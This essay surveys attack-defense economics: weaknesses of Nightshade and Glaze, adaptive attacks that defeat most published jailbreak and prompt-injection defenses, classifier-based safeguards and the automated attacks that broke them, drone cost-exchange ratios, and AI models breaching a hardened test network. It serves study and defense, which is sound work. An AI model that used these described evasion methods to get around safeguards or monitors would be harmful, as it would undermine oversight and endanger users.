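Altering pictures raises AI companies' costs somewhat, but the companies don't seem to have published what they spend on dealing with protected pictures. Zhao compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch to stop people stealing it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. The same article repeats a claim that companies would have to find and remove each altered picture individually, which sounds very expensive. LightShed showed that a program can find the altered pictures, which makes the work much less expensive.

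Suppose a company collects a billion pictures, a million of them protected with Nightshade, and its detector misclassifies 0.02% of the protected pictures and 0.02% of the ordinary ones. It would miss 200 protected pictures and wrongly flag about 200,000 ordinary ones. If the company threw out everything flagged, it would lose 0.12% of its collection. The 200 missed pictures would probably show many different subjects, while the early test needed 300 altered samples to corrupt one subject. A new version of Nightshade might fool the detector for a while, but only on pictures that artists had not yet posted.

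If companies threw out the protected pictures, that would be a good result for artists who only want to stay out of the training data. Nightshade's makers say companies have ignored opt-out lists, but Nightshade would give companies some reason to leave the pictures out. Making the alteration easy to detect would even help here. However, a company that can easily clean the pictures might keep them instead.

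Someone who wants to copy a particular artist needs that artist's work, but they may have to remove Glaze's protection from very few pictures. *BridgePure* (2024), which tested another way of doing this, used just 20 paintings by an artist who had given permission. Glaze may still put off a casual imitator who doesn't know how to remove the protection or can't be bothered, but it probably adds little work for anyone determined to copy that artist's style.

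## What happens to defenses of AI models when attackers know how they work?

Most published defenses that rely on a model to recognize an attack have failed once someone designed attacks against them. The defenses that have lasted better have more limited goals. Some provide a narrow but proven guarantee, some limit what a fooled model can do, and some only make an attack take longer.

The attacks fall into three main types. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it, such as a photo of a panda with faint noise that makes a program label it a gibbon. (Cloaked photos use the same effect to protect the person pictured.) A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against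 its user.

A jailbreaker sees the chatbot's answer and can try again at once, while someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn what an AI agent did after reading them. But a successful injection like this can do more damage than a jailbreak, because the agent may have access to the user's passwords, files and email account.

### The image classifiers

Researchers first learned how fragile such defenses are from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all of them. The next year, working with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, the calculation an attacker uses to find which small changes to a picture will most affect the answer. They broke six of those seven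 completely and one partly.

In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 more defenses. This was perhaps the most discouraging result, because the designers knew about the earlier failures and had tried to run adaptive tests, but hadn't attacked their own work hard enough.

We can't infer from these counts what share of all defenses would fail. The 2020 team picked its 13 defenses partly because they made good teaching examples. The 2018 sample is fairer because it came from a single conference, and one approach in it held up. In that approach, developers generate new attacks against the current version of the model throughout its training. Models trained this way resist the kinds of attacks they trained on, but not all other kinds. Training on a fixed list of old attacks works much less well.

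### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

Language models brought new attacks and, for a while, a return to weaker testing of defenses. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued that testing was worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. Many designers tested their defenses with published lists of jailbreaks, or with a general-purpose attack program they hadn't adjusted to the defense.

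The group used four methods to attack 12 recent defenses, choosing for each defense the methods they thought most likely to succeed. One method used gradients, and another trained a language model by rewarding it for attacks that worked. In the third, a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

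| How the defense works | Defenses tested | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording to the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% against each |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Uses a second model as a filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% against PIGuard, 90% or more against the others |
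| Runs a secret check on the model's behavior | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% against MELON; attackers also got past Data Sentinel in every case |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The new rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers used each paper's own test and the tests differ.

Tests of MELON give an idea of how much knowing a defense's design helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time on one model without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it full details. Secrecy therefore helped, but much less than the designers needed. The contest's participants weren't told which defense they faced, or that there might be one, and they still beat every challenge.

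That result fits Kerckhoffs's principle but goes a little further, because the attackers often didn't need to be told how a defense was designed. They could learn enough by trying things and watching what happened.

### How one defense can score 1% and 95%

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are defenses against prompt injection that a developer can add in a few minutes. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and tells the model which to follow. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. Attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time in a static test, but more than 95% of the time against both defenses in the adaptive test.

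The 1% comes from one combination of model and defense. The table gives results for three models, with the static rate first in each cell and the adaptive rate second.

| Model | No added defense | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

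The 1% result came from MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. The old attacks worked on it only 5% of the time without any added defense, so Spotlighting accounts for at most four percentage points of the result. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference in either test.

The two tests differ so much because they answer different questions. Let s(a) be 1 if attack a gets past the defense and 0 if it doesn't. A static test takes a list of n old attacks and reports their average:

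static rate = [s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)] / n

An adaptive test asks, for each task the attacker wants done, whether the attacker can find any attack that works:

adaptive result = the largest s(a) among all the attacks the attacker can find

The average success rate across attack attempts can be close to zero even when one of them succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 800 attempts, the limit in the automated search, the attacker is very unlikely to have failed every time. These figures assume that the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts, but the actual search did learn from them. When it beat Spotlighting on Gemini, it typically needed only about 14 attempts.

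In the human contest, fewer than 3% of the submissions against MELON succeeded on each of six models. A company could truthfully report that its defense stopped 97% of attempts by motivated attackers, even though attackers had beaten it. Across the 29 set-ups that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual's success rate was 75%.

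A static test can miss a defense's benefits as well as its weaknesses. Old attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a static test could not show whether Spotlighting helped. In the adaptive test, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would have broken it too.

Static tests remain common because they take few resources and are easy to repeat. Some designers are open about the limits of these tests. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defense that rewrites prompts before the model sees them, reports results only for attackers who don't know that a defense exists. It doesn't claim that the defense is robust against someone who knows the rewriting rule.

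### What an unlimited budget leaves out

Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, rather than how hard that would be. Cryptographers also set aside modest differences in effort, but with better reason, because breaking a good cipher would take more computing power than anyone has. A filter isn't secure in that sense if an attacker can beat it with a day on a rented computer cluster.

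It may still be useful. A shop's lock doesn't have to resist a thief with unlimited time, because the owner will be back in the morning. The assumption leaves out several things that limit real attackers:

- They have to pay for their attempts, in money or in time.
- A provider can ban an account that keeps setting off alarms.
- They usually see less than a researcher does. In tests of the filters, the search could see how confident the filter was, which a commercial service would normally keep to itself.
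- Many have little skill, and give up or go elsewhere.

The researchers accept part of this. They describe filters as useful but limited, because they can stop unsophisticated attackers.

The assumption that an attacker can make many tries against the target and see the results seems least realistic for prompt injection. A person who plants instructions on a web page can't easily watch 800 agents read them, but could make the many tries they need on a different agent first. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) refined malicious pages against one model, then showed them unchanged to agents running on two others. The pages worked between 84% and 95% of the time on average.

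### Web agents and the price of suspicion

That study, published in November 2026, tested agents that browse websites for a user. The researchers built pages with pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices but led to a false login page, an unwanted permission or a harmful download. Some agents worked from screenshots alone, while others could also read a list of the page's buttons and links. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against 10 defenses for the first kind of agent and 11 for the second.

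The published figures suggest that, for most of these defenses, the 92% success rate came mainly from a new style of pop-up, and that adapting the attack to the specific defense added little. Before anyone adapted them to a particular defense, the same pop-ups already succeeded about 78% of the time on average against the first group of defenses and 81% against the second. Most of the defenses barely worked on them, yet several had held attack success near zero on an older set of pop-ups that stated their malicious purpose openly.

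SnapGuard, which looks for visual signs of an injection in screenshots, is the clearest exception. Unadapted attacks succeeded 16% of the time against one kind of agent and 24% against the other. After attackers revised them for at most ten rounds, those rates rose to 81% and 78%.

The researchers then retrained a detector on their own attack pages, and the attacks' success rates against it fell from 91.5% and 87% to zero. But retraining also made the detector more likely to flag pop-ups in general. It flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1%. Pop-ups are so common on the web that few people would put up with an agent that stopped at most of them. The zero success rate was also measured on a fixed set of attacks, not on new ones designed to evade the retrained detector.

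Jailbreak detectors face the same trade-off. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations. Each was set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. When attackers knew the detector and had full access to the model, the detectors caught between 0% and 28% of attacks.

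The team also tried harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. Seven existing detectors wrongly flagged between 3% and 55% of them. SelfDefend, which had the highest false alarm rate, caught 99% of the unadapted jailbreaks. SaP had the lowest, but it caught only 73% of the unadapted jailbreaks and none of the adapted ones. Adding alarming but harmless prompts to the detectors' training usually reduced false alarms, but often made the detectors miss more attacks.

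Zhang and Zhao's team proposes its own detector, which tracks how a prompt's internal representation changes as it passes through the model. It caught 76% of adapted attacks on one model and 85% on another, and flagged only 2% of the alarming but harmless prompts, which is a large improvement. But the team also designed the attack used to test it, and ran the test on two older, fairly small models. The history of image classifiers is a reason to wait until someone else has tried to defeat the detector.

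Even a 5% false alarm rate produces many false alarms when most users are honest. Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks. A detector that catches 95% of the jailbreaks and flags 5% of everything else will flag about 50,900 prompts a day. Only 950 of those will be jailbreaks, so more than 98% of the flagged prompts will be harmless. The provider will probably make the detector less sensitive, which makes it easier for attackers to evade.

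### Guarantees that hold against any attack

Certified robustness offers a way out of the cycle of defense and attack for image classifiers. It is a mathematical proof that no change to an image below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including those nobody has invented yet, so knowing how the defense works doesn't help an attacker find one that succeeds.

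The method that scales best to large models is called randomized smoothing. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out exactly how much protection it gives. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a vote. A small malicious change can't shift the vote far, because it is lost among much larger random changes. If the winning label gets a share p of the vote, where p is above one half, no change smaller than R can make it lose:

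R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. R limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each color value, with color values on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ at 0.5, a 90% vote gives a guarantee of 0.64, and a 99% vote gives 1.16. Adding more noise increases R for a given vote, but it makes the pictures harder to recognize, so the vote gets closer. Because the program estimates the vote from a sample, the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

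In 2019, the best version of randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer, could correctly label and certify 49% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, against changes of up to 0.5. By 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and others had raised this to 71% by cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. The guarantee is real, but it covers only tiny changes. A typical test picture has about 150,000 color values, and a change of 0.5 spread evenly across them moves each by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step scale. The proof doesn't cover a change as large as a visible sticker on a road sign.

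Text is harder still, because it's not obvious what counts as a small change to a sentence. One method from 2023, called erase-and-check, deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. If an attacker has added a limited amount of text to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions will be the original request, so the filter can check it without the added text. The guarantee still depends on the filter recognizing that request as harmful. It also covers only added text up to a chosen length, while a person writing a jailbreak can rephrase the whole request.

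### Taking the dangerous permissions away

Another approach is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and limit the damage they can do. This assumption is reasonable because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and has to work out which parts to obey. Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, summarizes 2026 research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that found models can't reliably tell these sources apart. If so, adding more instructions to the stream is unlikely to fix the problem.

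Ordinary software around a model can withstand adaptive attacks that defeat the model's own defenses. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets, adapting over hundreds of rounds. It made over 20,000 attempts on nine set-ups and eventually beat every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defense that held was a filter in the application's code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

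That task suited the filter, because the developers had planted the secrets and knew what to look for. A rule that blocks every harmful piece of advice is much harder to write than one that blocks a particular password.

Developers can apply the same idea to an agent's actions. Suppose an assistant can read a user's private files, read web pages written by strangers and send messages. An attacker could write a page that tricks it into sending the files to someone. If the developer removes any one of those abilities, that attack fails, however persuasive the page is. An assistant that can't send messages might still summarize the page wrongly, but it can't send anyone the user's files.

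CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is designed to keep more of an agent's usefulness. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools, so it can fill in blanks in the plan but can't add steps. Ordinary code tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that break a rule, such as sending a private document to an address from a stranger's email. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

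Seven percentage points is a modest price. For comparison, putting the PIGuard filter in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the tasks it completed from 74% to 39%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 71% of the time. (The two tests used different set-ups, so this is only a rough comparison.)

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their main test because most of their attacks were bound to fail against such designs. Once the agent's plan is fixed, nothing in a web page can change it. The researchers also warn that these designs suit only some tasks. If a user tells an agent to open an email from the boss and do whatever it asks, the agent can't write the plan until it has read the email, and the protection largely disappears. Somebody also has to write the rules correctly. And the design doesn't prevent jailbreaks, in which the user asks the model for harmful text.

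### Classifiers that cost attackers time

The best results against jailbreaks so far come from layers of classifiers, separate programs that watch a conversation and cut it off if it turns dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the latest version of Anthropic's system, which screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

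The company's previous version checked questions and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look innocent by itself. The new version judges the answer together with the question. A check that takes very little compute, reusing calculations the chatbot has already made, runs on every conversation. It sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier that takes more compute, and the system combines the two scores. Because the first check doesn't refuse anything by itself, it can flag conversations on weaker evidence.

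Anthropic paid people to attack several versions. They had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The table counts an attack as serious if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost (previous version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
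| Previous version | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In about 1,736 hours of work, the testers found one serious attack on the final version, which took them 30 hours to find. Nobody found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions. The system refused only one ordinary query in 2,000, so a provider has little reason to switch it off.

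The evidence that each version is safer than the last is weaker than it looks. If the final version were no safer than the previous one, testers would have found between three and four serious attacks on average in 198,000 attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The drop in cost is far more certain. A paid contest also doesn't attract every kind of attacker. Experts outside the program found a way to get the two-stage version to answer all the questions, though it took considerable effort and automated tools.

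A month later, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reported an automated attack that beat the classifiers Anthropic was using in late November 2025. The team, mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had spent months developing it. The attack needed 660,000 queries, which cost about $330. Many of them set off alarms, but the team used accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been banned. The researchers therefore recommend adding a layer that looks for suspicious patterns across many queries, because judging each conversation separately isn't enough.

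Anthropic's own researchers later ran the attack against the company's newest classifiers. In a small test with 25 harmful prompts, it got past them 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). The researchers also tested the belief that a jailbroken model gives worse answers because the jailbreak confuses it. Across 28 jailbreaks, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its performance on science questions, but the most capable model, Opus 4.6, lost less than 8%. The researchers advise companies not to rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's performance.

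The classifiers still hinder people who don't have months to work on an attack. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's experts took minutes to find a general way around the safeguards of one model but several hours for a model of the next generation, roughly a fortyfold increase. The AI Security Institute adds that the models came out only six months apart and that the gain applies to certain kinds of harmful request.

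The institute's experts have jailbroken every model they have tested, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, its announcement of the automated attack. In May 2026, The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the institute's testers had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Needing six hours to jailbreak a model is enough to discourage a casual attacker and may get their account noticed, but protection varies by company and topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking the latest models takes 30 minutes with some companies and five hours with others. On topics the companies have worked less hard to protect, it takes about ten minutes.

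FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found a similar spread in July among four leading models tested under identical conditions. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Two months earlier, the group had reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that attackers with little skill could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98% to 100% of the time, so someone who gives up on a well-defended chatbot can switch to that one.

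## Who pays more as each side adapts, the attacker or the defender?

Which side pays more depends on the defense and how much it has to cover. A defender who fires a missile at a cheap drone can spend a hundred times what the attacker spent, while one who sends up a small interceptor drone may spend less than the attacker. In software, AI has made finding flaws cheap for both sides, but the defender also has to fix them on every affected machine.

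### A missile and an interceptor drone against the same target

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attack divided by what that attack cost the attacker. If it is above 1, the defender pays more.

The usual example is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range drone that crashes into a fixed target. Choussat, who researches military technology at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, writes that the United States has been spending millions of dollars to intercept Shaheds over the Strait of Hormuz, although each costs a five-figure sum. The table uses round numbers from those ranges, $3 million for a missile and $30,000 for a Shahed. The interceptor drone's price and both hit rates are assumptions.

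| | Missile | Interceptor drone |
|---|---|---|
| Price per shot | $3 million | $3,000 |
| Chance that a shot hits | 90% | 30% |
| Average cost per Shahed stopped | $3.3 million | $10,000 |
| Cost-exchange ratio | 111 | 0.33 |

The interceptor drone misses far more often but is still much cheaper. On these numbers, the defender pays less than the attacker if at least one interceptor in ten hits.

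The ratio leaves out the value of what the Shahed would destroy. Suppose it has a 50% chance of reaching a power station, where it would do $20 million of damage. Ignoring it would cost $10 million on average, so the missile is worth firing despite the bad ratio. If the Shahed is heading for a $50,000 shed, the missile costs more than the damage it would prevent.

Production limits can matter more than price. If an attacker builds 100 Shaheds a day and the defender receives 20 missiles a month, the defender could afford every shot and still run out of missiles on the first day. The attacker can make this worse by mixing in cheap decoys. Interceptor drones are easier to build in large numbers, but each has to launch near the Shahed's path, and someone has to spot the Shahed in time. A country therefore needs crews and sensors in many places, and the table doesn't include their cost.

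A bad ratio is therefore a reason to worry about a long campaign, but it is little help in deciding whether to fire at a particular drone. A defender with 50 times the attacker's budget can sustain a ratio of 20 for years if the factories can keep up.

### Moves and countermoves in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have had more than four years to adapt to each other's drones. Most of the small drones there carry a camera and have a human pilot. According to Choussat, radio jamming has been the most important defense against them. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands or the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate. It affects every vulnerable drone in range, so the cost per drone stopped can be very low. This gave attackers a strong reason to find a way around jamming.

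One way around jamming was to replace the radio link with a thin fiber-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. Such drones appeared at the front in 2024. Pilots can now steer them from up to 40 kilometers away, and jamming doesn't affect them.

Another was to let software on the drone take over for the last part of the flight, so that it can still hit its target after losing the radio link. Choussat says this upgrade costs about $500, roughly the price of a basic attack drone. He also says that 75% of drones of some types never reach their targets. If a $500 drone gets through a quarter of the time, each hit costs the attacker an average of $2,000. The upgrade doubles the price of the drone, so it lowers the cost per hit if more than half of the upgraded drones get through.

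That calculation also shows how attacks can still be worth making when a defense stops most of them. Even with a 75% failure rate, hitting a vehicle costs the attacker only $2,000. Choussat attributes about 80% of the war's casualties to drone strikes, even though defenders stop so many of the drones.

As jamming became less reliable, defenders relied more on physical obstacles and on shooting drones down. Nets, guns and interceptor drones can stop a drone however its pilot sends commands, but guns and interceptors work better against some drones than others. A Shahed follows a fairly predictable path and costs enough to be worth chasing. A small piloted drone can hide among trees until it is too close to stop, and is hard to distinguish from a bird on radar. Choussat says defenders usually treat shooting at these as a last resort, because they can easily spend more than the drone is worth.

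Jammers are still somewhat useful because they stop older drones and force the attacker to pay for cable or extra electronics. But a defender who relies on them as if attackers had no way around them would repeat the mistake of relying on the fort in Kahn and Mann's swamp after someone had built a second road.

### What happened to the chicken wire

In the dispute over *Slaughterbots*, Paul Scharre predicted that people would rush to buy chicken wire if an enemy built enough small drones to threaten a city. Something like this has happened in Ukraine. Choussat describes miles-long corridors of netting over roads there, and some netting even in cities. Without it, Choussat says, drones would constantly threaten transport. Scharre was right that a simple barrier can work against real drones and that people will put one up when the danger is bad enough.

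His critics can point out that most of this netting protects routes. A net 10 meters wide over 10 kilometers of road covers a tenth of a square kilometer, and covering a city of 100 square kilometers would take a thousand times as much netting. Drones can also get under a net's edges or follow something large enough to tear a hole in it.

But Scharre was talking about people protecting their own homes, which would be surprisingly affordable. If a city has a million homes, each with a total of four windows and doors, and covering each opening costs $25, the whole job costs $100 million, or about the price of 33 of the missiles in the table. The harder problem is that people have to leave home for food, work and medical care. Choussat also doubts that most of them would have sealed up their apartments before the attack. Wire is cheap enough that a government that took the threat seriously could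 stockpile it and solve part of the problem, but it would have to do so before the public was frightened.

### Choussat's case that defenses will fall short

Choussat's main worry is an attack on a city with thousands of small drones that find people without a pilot's help. He argues that such drones will be easier to build than good battlefield drones, because a weapon meant to kill civilians indiscriminately doesn't have to tell friend from enemy or cope with camouflage.

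He argues that each of the available defenses can protect a particular place but not a whole residential area. Jammers cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and these drones have no pilot. Interceptors need a clear view, which buildings block. Devices that destroy electronics with an electric pulse might catch many drones in the open, but walls would shelter those that had already spread through the city. Defenders also have to install these defenses in advance, so the attacker can study them first. He thinks weaker states would want such weapons most, to deter stronger ones, and that cheap swarms will eventually be available to everyone, whether in 5 years or 15.

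In *'Slaughterbots' and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, Nicholas Weaver (2017), a computer security researcher whose company develops low-cost drones, pointed out that "low cost" in a military program can still mean a great deal of money, while a town or police force would find a million-dollar system outrageously expensive. Police also can't fill a street with bullets or lasers. They need a defense that would at most injure a bystander hit by mistake, and that they can keep in a patrol car without a security clearance. Weaver wanted governments to start funding many small research projects at once, so that factories could produce these defenses quickly when needed.

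The war in Ukraine supports much of what Choussat says about jamming, but it is weaker evidence about cities far from a front line. Small drones have short ranges, so an attacker would need a way to bring thousands of them close. If a large aircraft carries them, the defender has a much better target. A $3 million missile that brings down an aircraft carrying 1,000 drones costs $3,000 per drone stopped, which is probably near the price of each drone. Smuggling the drones in would avoid the missile, but it would give police and intelligence services a chance to find them. The defenses Choussat considers are least effective once the drones have spread out, so much depends on how often defenders can stop them before then.

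The technology may also take longer than he expects. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with an interview podcast, that drones in Ukraine were mostly remote-controlled and didn't really work together. He expected large cooperating swarms eventually, probably over several decades.

A more basic objection is that drone defense could get better as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, suggested this might be true of defense against swarms, though probably not of missile defense. They wrote before the fighting in Ukraine showed what cheap drones could do, but their reasoning explains why a defense that looks hopeless on a small budget can work on a large one.

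### When more spending on both sides helps the defender

People often describe the balance between attack and defense with a single number, such as three dollars of attack to overcome each dollar of defense. That assumes the number stays the same if both sides double their budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe, who were then at Oxford University, let it change with the amount the defender spends:

R(D) = D / A(D)

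D is the defender's spending, and A(D) is the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success. A higher R means attacking is easier.

Their simplest example is a border wall. Suppose, using invented prices, that a wall costs $1 million per kilometer and the border is 100 kilometers long. A defender with $50 million can wall off half of it. The attacker goes around the end at a cost of $1 million, so R is 50. If the defender doubles the budget to $100 million and closes the gap, the attacker has to break through at a cost of $20 million, 20 times as much as before, and R falls to 5.

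The Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications before the Second World War, didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice as much to spend.

They expect that in many conflicts, rising budgets will help the attacker at first and the defender later. While both sides have little, extra money mostly helps the attacker exploit places the defender hasn't covered. Once the defender has enough to cover nearly everything, the attacker runs out of such places.

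A calculation simpler than their own model shows how this could happen in software. Suppose a program contains 100 security flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, which rises as both spend more on searching. The defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. The attacker can then use only the flaws it found and the defender missed, which number 100 × p × (1 − p) on average.

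If p is 10%, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. At 50% the attacker has 25, so more searching by both sides has made the program less safe. The number falls back to 9 at 90% and to about 1 at 99%. Even then, the attacker has a 63% chance of having at least one usable flaw, and one may be enough. The defender therefore has to search extremely thoroughly before the program is close to safe.

The good ending depends on several assumptions:

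- The number of flaws is limited, and programmers don't add new ones as fast as others remove the old ones.
- The defender searches as well as the attacker does.
- Repairs reach users before attackers do.

If both sides used the same AI model, they would tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who ran the model first could fix most of the flaws the attacker would find. This is a good reason for AI companies to give software makers early access to new models.

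Many defenders won't search as hard as attackers do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies invest in defense. Large technology companies do, and some have started to pay for speculative AI defenses. An organization that spends nothing stays vulnerable while the attackers' tools improve. So society as a whole could reach the point where more investment helps defenders, even if thousands of hospitals, schools and small firms never do.

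*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, because the phrase can refer to the amount of damage, the difficulty of an attack or the risk of war, and estimates of what attackers spend vary widely. The sensible aim is to move the balance toward defense, whatever it is now, but someone dividing a budget between searching and repairing still needs to know which would move it further.

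### A $168 break-in

On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network had strong security controls and that its builders hadn't planted a way in.

The network, called Zero Energy, imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. The models started with a connection to it but no passwords, and their goal was to take administrative control of the research systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the institute gave them only that goal. The models formed ideas about how the defenses worked, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools.

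| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Experts had spent five months building the test network, and the institute had expected it to last for some time.

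Progress had been fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier and much easier test, a small network with weak defenses. The AI Security Institute found that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

The December result is better evidence of what an attack costs than of how likely one is to succeed against a real company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alarms. One of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons, and the software was missing recent patches. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

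The test's lack of a security team may matter most. A person who noticed something strange during a 15-hour break-in could disconnect machines and change passwords, and the attacker would have to start again. The test can't show how often that would happen. But the institute notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the attack.

A company builds its defenses once and uses them against every attack, including attacks by far weaker opponents, so the cost of five months of expert work divided by $168 should not be treated as a cost-exchange ratio. The $168 is worrying because even if a new defense made the same break-in ten times as expensive, it would cost $1,680, which a rival or a criminal group that wanted the firm's research would hardly notice. A defense that works by raising costs has to raise them enormously, or it has to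 add a risk of getting caught that makes the attacker's computing budget irrelevant.

Most attackers can't use these two models with the safeguards off, but they can use open models, whose weights are public. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in hacking ability, and in July 2026 it reported that the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps. If they do, companies have some months to prepare for what the institute saw in its laboratory.

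### Proofs that cover every input

The same kind of AI can help defenders use formal verification, which used to be too expensive because it took so much labor. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof line by line to show that a program has a particular property. Like the guarantees for image classifiers, such a proof covers every input within its limits. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

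In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that many programs share. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the standard defenses are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs.

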